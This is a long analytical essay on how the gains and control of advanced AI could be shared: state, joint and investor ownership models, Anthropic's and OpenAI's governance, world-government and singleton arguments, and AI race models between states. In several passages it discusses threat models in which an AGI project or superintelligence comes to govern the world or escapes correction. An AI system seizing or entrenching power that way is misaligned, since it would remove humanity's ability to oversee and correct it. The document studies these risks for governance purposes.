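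Taking over today's AI companies would be expensive, because the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is nearly a fifth of annual federal spending. The government could avoid most of this cost by starting its own laboratory, or by making companies fill its orders first, which American defence law already allows.

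Allies would have reason to be wary of an American project. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both agreed to end it. But as Bostrom recalls, Congress passed a law in 1946 that shut Britain out, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

### A shared laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member country one vote on its council and publishes its results. In 1994 the council approved the Large Hadron Collider, which first ran in 2008. CERN's openness and slow pace suit particle physics, where stolen results do little harm and no country risks losing a war by finishing late. Staff from dozens of countries, some with diplomatic protection, would make an AGI laboratory much easier to spy on. The laboratory would also have to outpace private companies,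 unless its members banned them from competing.

A UN-run project would have the same problems on a larger scale. It could give everyone on earth an equal share of the profits, which no other model promises. But no international body runs a leading AI project today, and the leading companies and countries would have to give up the most. Any permanent member of the Security Council might be able to block decisions. The voting might not be very fair either, since one vote per country would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much say as India.

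### What Intelsat did

Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite communications system alone. It chose to share one to impress developing countries during the Cold War, and because the telephone company AT&T would probably have served only rich ones. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements, and by 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered the world.

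Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules kept it from falling below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5% from partners for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but couldn't block it forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

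The United States got this early control by promising to renegotiate. Under new agreements that took effect in 1973, its share of the vote could not exceed 40%, and an American company lost the right to manage the system. The US government had expected to lose influence as its technical lead shrank, and it cared most about the early choices, such as which type of satellite to use.

An AI lead might instead grow, if AGI helps its owner build better AI. A promise to renegotiate in five years could then be worth very little, because the partners might have far less bargaining power when the time comes. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance is increasing.

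### MacAskill's international project

MacAskill turns the precedent into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he hopes that China will join too. Taiwan could join later.

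The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Every country that agreed not to train the most advanced models by itself would receive part of a further 10%, and other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Training runs of that size should give the project enough of a lead to pause when something looks dangerous.

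As with Intelsat, the United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States and all the other founders together would have 67%, just enough. But companies and individuals could own shares without voting. If they bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds on its own. The only check on it would then be that five other founders had to agree.

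MacAskill's proposal includes safeguards in case American goodwill fails. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could unlock them without most of the others. He proposes this only if it is technically feasible, which it may not be, because a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it.

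The 10% for outsiders is generous by the standards of foreign aid, but oddly divided. Half would be split equally among countries and half according to population. If the project made $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, Tuvalu would get about $26,000 per person and India about $6. Dividing it all by population would give everyone $12.

MacAskill tentatively prefers this plan to every other feasible option, but admits that it is unjust to exclude most of the world from governing the project. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading if several governments were involved, and that this alone might rule the plan out. The plan would also need a political shock, since few governments today would hand their best AI companies' work to a joint body.

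### How open global investment works

Private companies already build the leading models, and investors in many countries own parts of some of them. Bostrom's OGI proposal would build on this arrangement by widening that ownership and making it safer.

Anyone with the money could buy shares, including pension funds, charities and foreign governments. Even a rival such as China could invest, perhaps with each country limited to 20%. Bostrom hopes that part-owners would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. He thinks investing might make China's own projects smaller or less urgent, though he doesn't expect China to abandon them.

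A company can divide votes differently from profits. Of the three kinds of share in his example, anyone could buy the kind with the fewest votes, while the other two might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. If a company had 1,000 ordinary shares with one vote each and a single share with 1,000 votes, the owner of that single share would have half the votes but only about 0.1% of the profits.

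Investors would also need protection against expropriation (a government taking their property). The host government could promise not to nationalise the company, force foreigners to sell or impose confiscatory taxes. The company could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad. Bostrom also suggests a technical safeguard. For example, twelve countries could each hold a secret key, and the data centres would run only while at least five of them kept sending signed messages. It would then take eight countries to stop the company.

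The host government would still regulate the company. It could set safety standards, vet staff and block dangerous products, much as the American government closely supervises private arms manufacturers. Ordinary lawmaking might be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so Bostrom suggests holding regular meetings with senior officials or placing government representatives inside the company. He takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. A single company would have more time for safety, but the government would have to hold back its competitors.

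He intends OGI for the years before full superintelligence, after which people may need different institutions. Expecting such a switch may be optimistic, because the owners of the most valuable company in history would be well placed to resist any change that made them poorer.

### Is it more equal than public ownership?

Bostrom argues that OGI would be more equal than a project owned by the American public, even though rich people own most shares. He measures equality by the Gini coefficient, on which a higher number means more inequality.

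To calculate it, line up everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest, and plot how much the bottom 10% own together, then the bottom 20%, and so on. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a thin triangle:

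*B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

*G* = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958

For OGI, Bostrom starts with the coefficient for the world's wealth, 0.889, and raises it to between 0.90 and 0.92 because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but about 35% of all wealth.

His figure for shares is probably too low. Trammell and Patel thought the coefficient was above 0.9 within the United States alone. If the richest tenth of Americans held all American-owned shares in equal amounts, and the richest tenth of everyone else held the remaining shares in the same way, the coefficient would be 0.90 within each group. But if Americans owned half of the world's shares, 0.42% of humanity would own one half and 9.58% would own the other. The worldwide coefficient would then be 0.95, which would remove most of OGI's advantage.

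The result also depends on which alternative Bostrom compares OGI with. If a group of countries owned a project and divided it equally among their citizens, its coefficient would be 1 minus their share of the world's population. The United States and the European Union together have nearly 10% of the world's people, so their joint project would score about 0.90 and do at least as well as OGI on Bostrom's figures. On the same assumption about citizens, MacAskill's plan would score between about 0.60 and 0.85, depending on who bought the 23%. A UN project that belonged equally to everyone would score 0. Bostrom accepts that fairer designs are possible but doubts that governments would adopt them. His comparison is therefore a much weaker argument against sharing by treaty than against nationalisation.

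Taxes could help outsiders under any of these models. Bostrom expects them to widen OGI's advantage, because governments in many countries would tax their own shareholders. But he also says the tax on a company's profits goes mainly to the country where it is based, for now the United States.

#### The poorest half

Most people find it hard to get shares in leading AI companies. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the company and its founders sold 980 million shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That was only about 5% of the company, counting shares that staff have yet to claim. The seven founders still own about 10%.

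The *World Inequality Report 2022* found that the poorest half of humanity owned 2% of the world's wealth. Their share of the stock market is surely smaller, since a poor family's wealth is more likely to be a house or some animals. Even if they owned 2% of Anthropic, their stake would be worth about $9 each at the company's first-day value of $1.8 trillion, including unclaimed shares. Under an American public project, they would own nothing. For these four billion people, the difference between 0.96 and 0.91 is therefore worth at most $9 each per company, and only $900 if the share price rose 100-fold.

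#### Money and votes

Bostrom applies his coefficients to "financial gains and influence" together, but a company can divide its profits and its votes differently. Seven people direct 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to Anthropic's shareholders. If the remaining votes were distributed as unequally as share ownership worldwide, which has a coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for all votes would be 1 − 0.499 × 0.09, or about 0.96, the same as for the American public project.

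Even this figure understates the inequality, because a group with 50.1% of the votes wins every ordinary ballot if it stays united. The figure for the American project also understates it, because American voters would not have equal influence over a secret government programme, as Truman's experience shows. Profits and votes should be measured separately, and for votes it is more useful to ask who can win alone and who can block a decision.

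### Objections to OGI

A plan that sells influence gives rich people more of it. Bostrom replies that poor people would probably have even less say over a privately held company or an American government project. He adds that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them. This would be very difficult for a poor country, since one percent of Anthropic would cost about $18 billion, more than Malawi produces in a year. Norway's wealth fund, by contrast, is worth roughly as much as the whole company.

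A commenter on a version of the paper posted on LessWrong worried about the profit motive, citing the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and warned that the people who build a superintelligence might make it serve them at the expense of other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and the heads of charities misuse their positions too, and that governments could still ban harmful products. He thinks the choice may depend on how much one trusts the particular people who would lead the companies or the government project.

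He also sees OGI as having two vetoes, because a risky system needs the approval of both the company and its government. If each would wrongly approve a dangerous plan 30% of the time, and they judged independently, both would approve it only 9% of the time. But OGI encourages politicians to buy shares so that they will protect the company from seizure. This protects investors but weakens the government's veto, because regulators who stand to gain from a new model are less likely to stop it.

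#### Can the host be trusted?

A government that promises to respect foreign shareholders may change its mind once their company is the most powerful in the world. Bostrom thinks American property law offers better protection than a treaty. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the newer law. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but the army seized the land within a decade, after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court didn't award compensation until 1980. But shareholders, including foreign ones, can rely on the Fifth Amendment, which Congress can't repeal with an ordinary law.

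Bostrom admits that this has limits. The United States has frozen foreigners' assets during emergencies, and in the Second World War it interned Japanese Americans, many of whom lost their property. The Sioux case is also only partly reassuring, because a right to compensation does little good if the money comes a century late.

Property rights protect income from AI better than they protect access to it. The American order of June 2026 barred all foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models without taking anyone's shares. A foreign investor could keep her shares and dividends while her country's hospitals and cyber defences had no access to those models.

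Another commenter doubted that the model would work in China, where property rights are weaker and the Communist Party has more influence over companies and courts. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would count as OGI only if investors could reasonably rely on their rights. He said the problem affects how likely a Chinese version is, not how desirable it would be. By that reasoning, though, a host breaking its word could never count as a failure of OGI, because the host would no longer be practising it.

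A strong promise to investors also limits what voters can do later. Rules strict enough to stop a greedy president might also stop an elected parliament from sharing the gains more widely. Bostrom would allow an extra tax of, say, 10% on gains above $1 trillion, but considers tax rates near 100% incompatible with the model. Senator Sanders's proposed 50% tax on AI companies' stock lies in between.

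### What Anthropic's shareholders bought

Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing shows how one leading company divides profits and control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* describes the company's five classes of share. Public investors buy Class A shares, with one vote each. Class N shares, mainly for business partners, generally carry no votes. Employees other than the founders can hold Class E shares, which let them vote on a few matters but pay them nothing.

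The holders of two shares, neither of which pays profits, have most of the control over the company. One share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees must have no financial interest in the company. The trustees elect and can remove a majority of the board. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can choose directors who would.

The other share belongs to a company that the seven founders run. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei can't decide alone. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The founders' ordinary shares give each of them another 1.6% of the votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. Together they have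 about 61% of the votes. Someone who bought every Class A share on the market would still be outvoted and couldn't choose most of the board.

This comes close to OGI on profits, because people in many countries can now own part of a leading AI developer, but not on control. Bostrom's plan allows special shares for founders, but he would ideally spread votes widely too, and in his example some of the stronger shares go to citizens of countries that accept safety rules. No foreign government has a comparable role at Anthropic.

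One good argument for the arrangement is that investors who want quick profits can't easily force the company to release a dangerous model. The company warns them that its public mission may cost them money. Power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. But the public has to trust seven founders and a few trustees whom it didn't choose.

The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so the donation would be about $120 billion, or four times what the United States spent on foreign aid in 2025. Donating the shares would not reduce the founders' control much, because their special share gives them 50.1% of the votes however few ordinary shares they own. They would own about 2% of the company and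 still have a majority of the votes.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450 days begin, after which the founders' control ends and the company takes back the special share without paying for it. Ordinary shareholders would then decide general matters, while the trust would keep its power over the board.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI gives a nonprofit both a financial stake and control. When it restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later investment has probably reduced those percentages. The foundation also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards after the restructuring, which made it hard for one board to check the other.

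Bostrom hopes that organisations with a duty to all of humanity will own a significant part of AI companies, and the foundation is the nearest existing example. OpenAI is reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A 26% stake would then be worth $325 billion, far more than the Anthropic founders have pledged. Ordinary investors can't yet buy OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange, but the company may list as early as 2027.

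OpenAI's history is a warning about any plan that relies on wide ownership. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, many of the employees who demanded his return held valuable shares. Bostrom wants shareholders to defend their company against governments, but these shareholders defended OpenAI against its own board, whose job was to put humanity first.

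Anthropic's chief lawyer told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. The trust's legal powers look solid, but its trustees may face similar pressure. About 2,800 employees have vested shares worth at least $1 million each, according to an estimate in elDiarioAR's *Los “millonarios de papel” de la IA*. If the trust's directors stopped a profitable model for safety reasons, those employees could lose a lot of money and might threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI was worth a little over $80 billion when its staff revolted, and Anthropic is now worth about sixteen times that.

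## Would a common-good order need a single world authority?

Foreign shareholders, aid recipients and partners in a joint AI project all depend on powerful governments keeping their promises, and no court can force the strongest governments to do so. A world authority could enforce those promises, and it could also make every AI developer share its profits or follow the same safety rules. But nobody could then force the authority to keep its own promises.

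The singleton described in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) is a broader concept than a world government. A singleton needs two powers that the United Nations lacks: the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify as a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, even if it did little except prevent wars and most people hardly noticed it. A singleton might not need a central body. Suppose many countries adopt a moral code that requires them to favour others who follow it. Once enough large economies have joined, the rest lose more by staying out than by joining. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour, Bostrom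 counts the result as a singleton.

He thinks life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunters into chiefdoms, nations and international organisations. The recent trend is less clear. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

### Problems that need everyone

The best argument for a singleton is that some dangers remain as long as even one country refuses to cooperate. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world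 moves far enough away from its present "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law.
2. Countries can't reliably solve shared problems when their vital security interests conflict.
3. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Changing only the first feature or only the second would deal with some dangers. Bostrom thinks changing both would deal with most dangers, even if people's motives stayed the same.

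"Devastation" here means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be 8,300 people. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter those willing to die, so governments would have to catch them beforehand. He imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone, with AI checking the recordings. At $140 per person per year, this would cost about 0.9% of today's world output. But if one country refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, somebody there could still build a weapon that kills people in other countries.

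Competition can also cause harm that nobody wants. Bostrom and colleagues worry that countries that protect the digital minds working for them would lose out to countries that exploit them. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that protects its digital workers grows by 25% a year while the other grows by 30%. After twenty years, the first would be less than half the size of the second. A singleton could impose the same rules on both. One created before anybody won the AI race could also stop the winner from keeping everything.

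### Power in reserve

Bostrom and colleagues propose a standard called "conditional stabilization", which is weaker than requiring a permanent world authority. If a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, somebody must take the drastic steps needed to prevent it in time. This might mean creating a singleton, monitoring people intensively or suppressing dangerous knowledge. If no such danger appears, the standard requires none of these steps.

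A blogger could explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving the world only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a would-be tyrant would only need to switch it on.

One safeguard is to require several independent parties to approve any use of the system. Suppose there are five, each of which would approve 95% of genuine emergencies but also 20% of attempted abuses. If all five must agree, they let through only 0.03% of abuses, but they also block 23% of genuine emergencies. If only three must agree, they block almost no emergencies but let through about 6% of abuses. These figures assume that the five judge independently, which they are least likely to do in a panic.

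For about three centuries, a consul of the Roman republic could appoint a dictator in a crisis, for a particular task and for no more than six months. Dictators generally stepped down on time. But Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both commanded armies that were more loyal to them than to the republic, and an AI army could be just as loyal to whoever controlled it.

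Reserve powers are safest while somebody else can still take them back. A singleton can, by definition, defeat any threat to its supremacy, so nobody could reverse its creation without its consent. No other emergency measure is irreversible in this way, which makes creating a singleton the worst one to rely on.

### No rival and no refuge

Bostrom also gives the main argument against a singleton, which is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a country is badly governed today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and successful neighbours may inspire reform. About three million East Germans had moved west by the time their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Under a world state, people would have no other country to move to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* also makes this point, and adds that voters' ignorance would be an even bigger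 problem under a world government than it is in national elections. A singleton could deliberately preserve different kinds of society within its borders, but a bad one could abolish them.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government could make totalitarian rule last. He notes on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes were fairly brief. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to let future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders see abroad may weaken their belief. A totalitarian world government would not face this problem because there would be no freer countries.

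AI could also solve the succession problem, since a machine could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death without aging or changing its goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a world government's constitution could last extremely long if AI helped preserve it and the government had no rival states. Even a well-meant constitution would then be a problem, because later generations might be unable to correct its mistakes.

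In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raises this to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. He calls the 5% a guess and says he has never lost sleep over it. He made it long before today's AI, which strengthens his argument about succession. One reader objected that a world government would have no foreign enemy to justify seizing more power. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the people Stalin persecuted were accused of being enemies at home.

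*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies a similar criticism to rule by a superintelligence, which it calls a "catastrophic single point of failure". Institutions often decay unnoticed, and greater intelligence doesn't solve this if the decay affects the AI's own goals. The paper favours many centres of authority with different designs. But this works only if the centres really are different, since a single hidden flaw could mislead ten governments that all relied on copies of one model.

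### A world government nobody planned

A singleton could also appear without a treaty or a vote. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes how the first AGI project might become one. The project's board decides what its AI should obey. If an intelligence explosion gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board can disarm other countries or stop them from building superintelligence, and so in effect govern the world. Forethought thinks this is less likely if a private company builds AGI first, because the government of its home country could take it over.

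The note argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by several democracies. Companies have little experience of governing political power, and if one government in the project became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes in advance, because under one person, one vote, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

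It offers less support for giving every country a vote, partly because of a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of respondents overall thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was still 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. This is a reasonable way to measure diversity of opinion, since the billionth voter probably adds few new ideas, but a poor way to measure whose interests are safe, because that last order of magnitude contains most of humanity. Forethought does want outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Without those benefits and assurances,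 a frightened country might steal the model or bomb the data centres.

### Several powers, a few shared rules

Some proposals would keep several AI powers but restrict what they can do to one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against the United States trying to monopolise advanced AI, because rivals would probably respond with hostile countermeasures. Its "Multipolar Strategy" would have the great powers deter one another, keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and protect their own economic and military strength.

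*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores using safeguards in AI hardware to support promises between states. A state could promise that its AI work won't significantly change the balance of power among the major states, or it could promise only not to threaten other countries' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A leading country is more likely to accept the narrower promise, because it could still become ten times richer than its rivals. Neither promise would give a country such as Kenya a share of the profits, though Kenya would benefit if the great powers avoided a war.

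*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes American federalism as its model. Treaties and standards bodies would set common rules on existential risks and basic rights, while countries would try different rules on other matters. When authorities have overlapping responsibilities, others can step in if one fails, though each may also assume another is handling the problem.

In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (2024), the political philosopher Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl make a more democratic case for keeping power spread out. They warn of two opposite dangers. In "collapse", fake content and failing identity systems destroy the shared information that democracies need. In "singularity", governments or companies gain power that voters can't hold to account. A world authority might prevent collapse by creating that kind of unaccountable power.

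In *Prof. Allen*, an interview with Gultasli, Allen says that human intelligence comes in many varieties, and that developers should build AI to complement them instead of trying to surpass a single thing called intelligence. She wants governments to break up concentrated technology companies, as the United States did in the early twentieth century, and to adopt a bill of rights against the powers of AI. She compares today's largest technology companies to the East India Company, which grew beyond Britain's control before the state eventually mastered it. She expects that nation-states can win this time too, after a hard struggle.

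Her plan would do more for ordinary voters than a balance of power between Washington and Beijing, but less about the vulnerable world, since breaking up one large developer could leave several smaller ones to supervise. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which also favours systems with many actors, concedes that "decentralization alone guarantees nothing".

### One pathogen in three worlds

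Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions if released once. Suppose twenty groups try to make it during the ten years before better vaccines and air filters remove the danger.

A singleton that stops each group with 99.9% reliability leaves a 2% chance of at least one release. Suppose instead that, under a treaty system, eighteen of the groups are in member states that are just as reliable, and the other two are in states that refused to join and stop only half of plots. The chance of a release is then 75%, nearly all of it from those two groups. In an unregulated multipolar world where every state stops half, a release is almost certain.

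The treaty system does much better if makers of the pathogen need something that only a few suppliers sell. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people couldn't simply buy their own machines. Suppose treaty members control all these companies, and the companies' checks stop nine out of ten groups in any country:

| World | Chance of a release without supplier checks | With supplier checks |
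|---|---|---|
| Singleton | 2% | 0.2% |
| Treaty system | 75% | 10% |
| Unregulated | Almost 100% | No common checks |

If Caplan is right that a single world state carries a 25% risk of lasting tyranny, and if such a tyranny would be as bad as a release, the choice between a world state and the treaty system depends on supplier checks. Without them, a world state lowers the risk of a release by 73 percentage points compared with the treaty system, so it is the better choice. With them, it lowers the risk by only 10 points, so the treaty system is better. The case for a world authority is therefore much stronger for weapons that people can make from ordinary materials than for those that depend on a few suppliers.

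A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could make mass surveillance unnecessary. If these defences arrived in five years instead of ten, and half as many groups had time to try, the treaty system's 10% risk would fall to about 5%.

An unregulated world might invent vaccines just as quickly but share them badly. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid vaccine. Treaty members could promise early doses to any country that accepts inspections. This would protect people who had no part in creating the danger and give the last few governments outside the treaty a reason to join.

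## Could rival states agree and keep the agreement?

A treaty can attract small countries by offering them early access to vaccines, but an agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without both the United States and China. Each would need to believe that the other wasn't secretly racing ahead, and that whoever built advanced AI first would keep its promises afterwards.

### Trading safety for speed

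*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the race model that research on windfall clauses later adapted. As in that version, the team with the highest capability minus safety (*c* − *s*) wins, and its safety level *s* is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The number of teams, *n*, also matters here, as does µ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.

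Suppose two states have an enmity of 1, µ is also 1, and neither state knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If they choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. If one then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is enmity, so it gains about 0.01*se*. But its AI is also one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. A state therefore gains by cutting safety whenever *se* is above 0.5, and the two keep cutting until safety falls to 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 or less, neither gains by cutting, so both take every precaution. In general, *n* states settle on a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

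The results change if the states know more. With two teams and µ at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Less hostility makes the race safer, whatever the teams know about each other. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak risks safety for speed, as does a leader that can see a close rival behind it. American and Chinese developers publish test results and can study each other's models, so they probably know enough about each other to make the race more dangerous. Extra competitors can also increase the danger. If all the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 42% to 67% when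 there are five teams.

As in the windfall version, a promised share in the winner's gains lowers enmity only to the extent that rivals believe the promise. For two states with an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 44%. If a share reduces the harm of losing by a third, enmity falls to 0.6 and the chance of disaster to 17%. But if each state thinks the other is only 50% likely to keep the promise, enmity falls by half as much, to 0.75, and the chance of disaster is still 33%.

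### Is racing rational?

The model assumes that the winner takes a huge prize and that the teams can't negotiate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive strategic advantage. They also think racing makes nuclear instability and AI safety failures more likely, and they conclude that it is in nobody's self-interest.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which a state would rather hold back if it expects its rival to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't, so better information about the rival wouldn't change its choice. Suppose that, in a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. The state should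 hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same.

This result is hopeful because inspectors can more easily raise a government's confidence from 50% to 70% than change what it wants. One state could also promise to hold back if the other does. However, *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. For such officials, racing might be worth 9 rather than 6, and they would need to be 90% sure that their rival would hold back.

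### Why a winner might not pay

Suppose the United States offers China a fifth of its AI profits every year if China stops trying to build superintelligence. The offer is attractive while China could still catch up. After several years without advanced research, China no longer could, and the United States would save a lot of money by ending the payments. Chinese officials can foresee this commitment problem, so they refuse the deal and keep racing. Paying everything at the start doesn't solve it, because China could take the money and keep racing anyway.

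*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, suggests a deal in which the leading state regularly shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state stays away from the most dangerous work in return. Because the lagging state keeps learning, it could start racing again if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. In the paper's model, the deal can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

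Whether rival states can reach and keep an agreement also depends on how far apart they are in AI. When the rewards for winning are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. A state that is very close behind may prefer to try to win, while one that is very far behind can't threaten anybody by resuming the race. American and Chinese models are a few months apart, which might leave room for a bargain. Kenya and Bangladesh have no AI race to resume, so by the same reasoning nobody has a reason to share the benefits with them.

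The paper cites the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its precedent. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though military alliances are part of the reason. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still dispute whether sharing peaceful nuclear technology did more harm than good.

Money and medicine may not be enough to persuade a great power to give up its own AI programme. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it, for example by giving another country a model's weights or a veto over when the model is released. A veto that China could enforce would be worth more to it than a promise of dividends, but it would be much harder to get the US Congress to approve one.

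Nuclear weapons may make the commitment problem less severe between great powers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't give anyone a reliable first strike or a perfect missile defence. No one could rehearse such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or keep them off computer networks. If he is right, a country with enough nuclear weapons would still have some power over the winner of the AGI race, but a country without them, such as Brazil, would not. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent soon might attack while it still had one.

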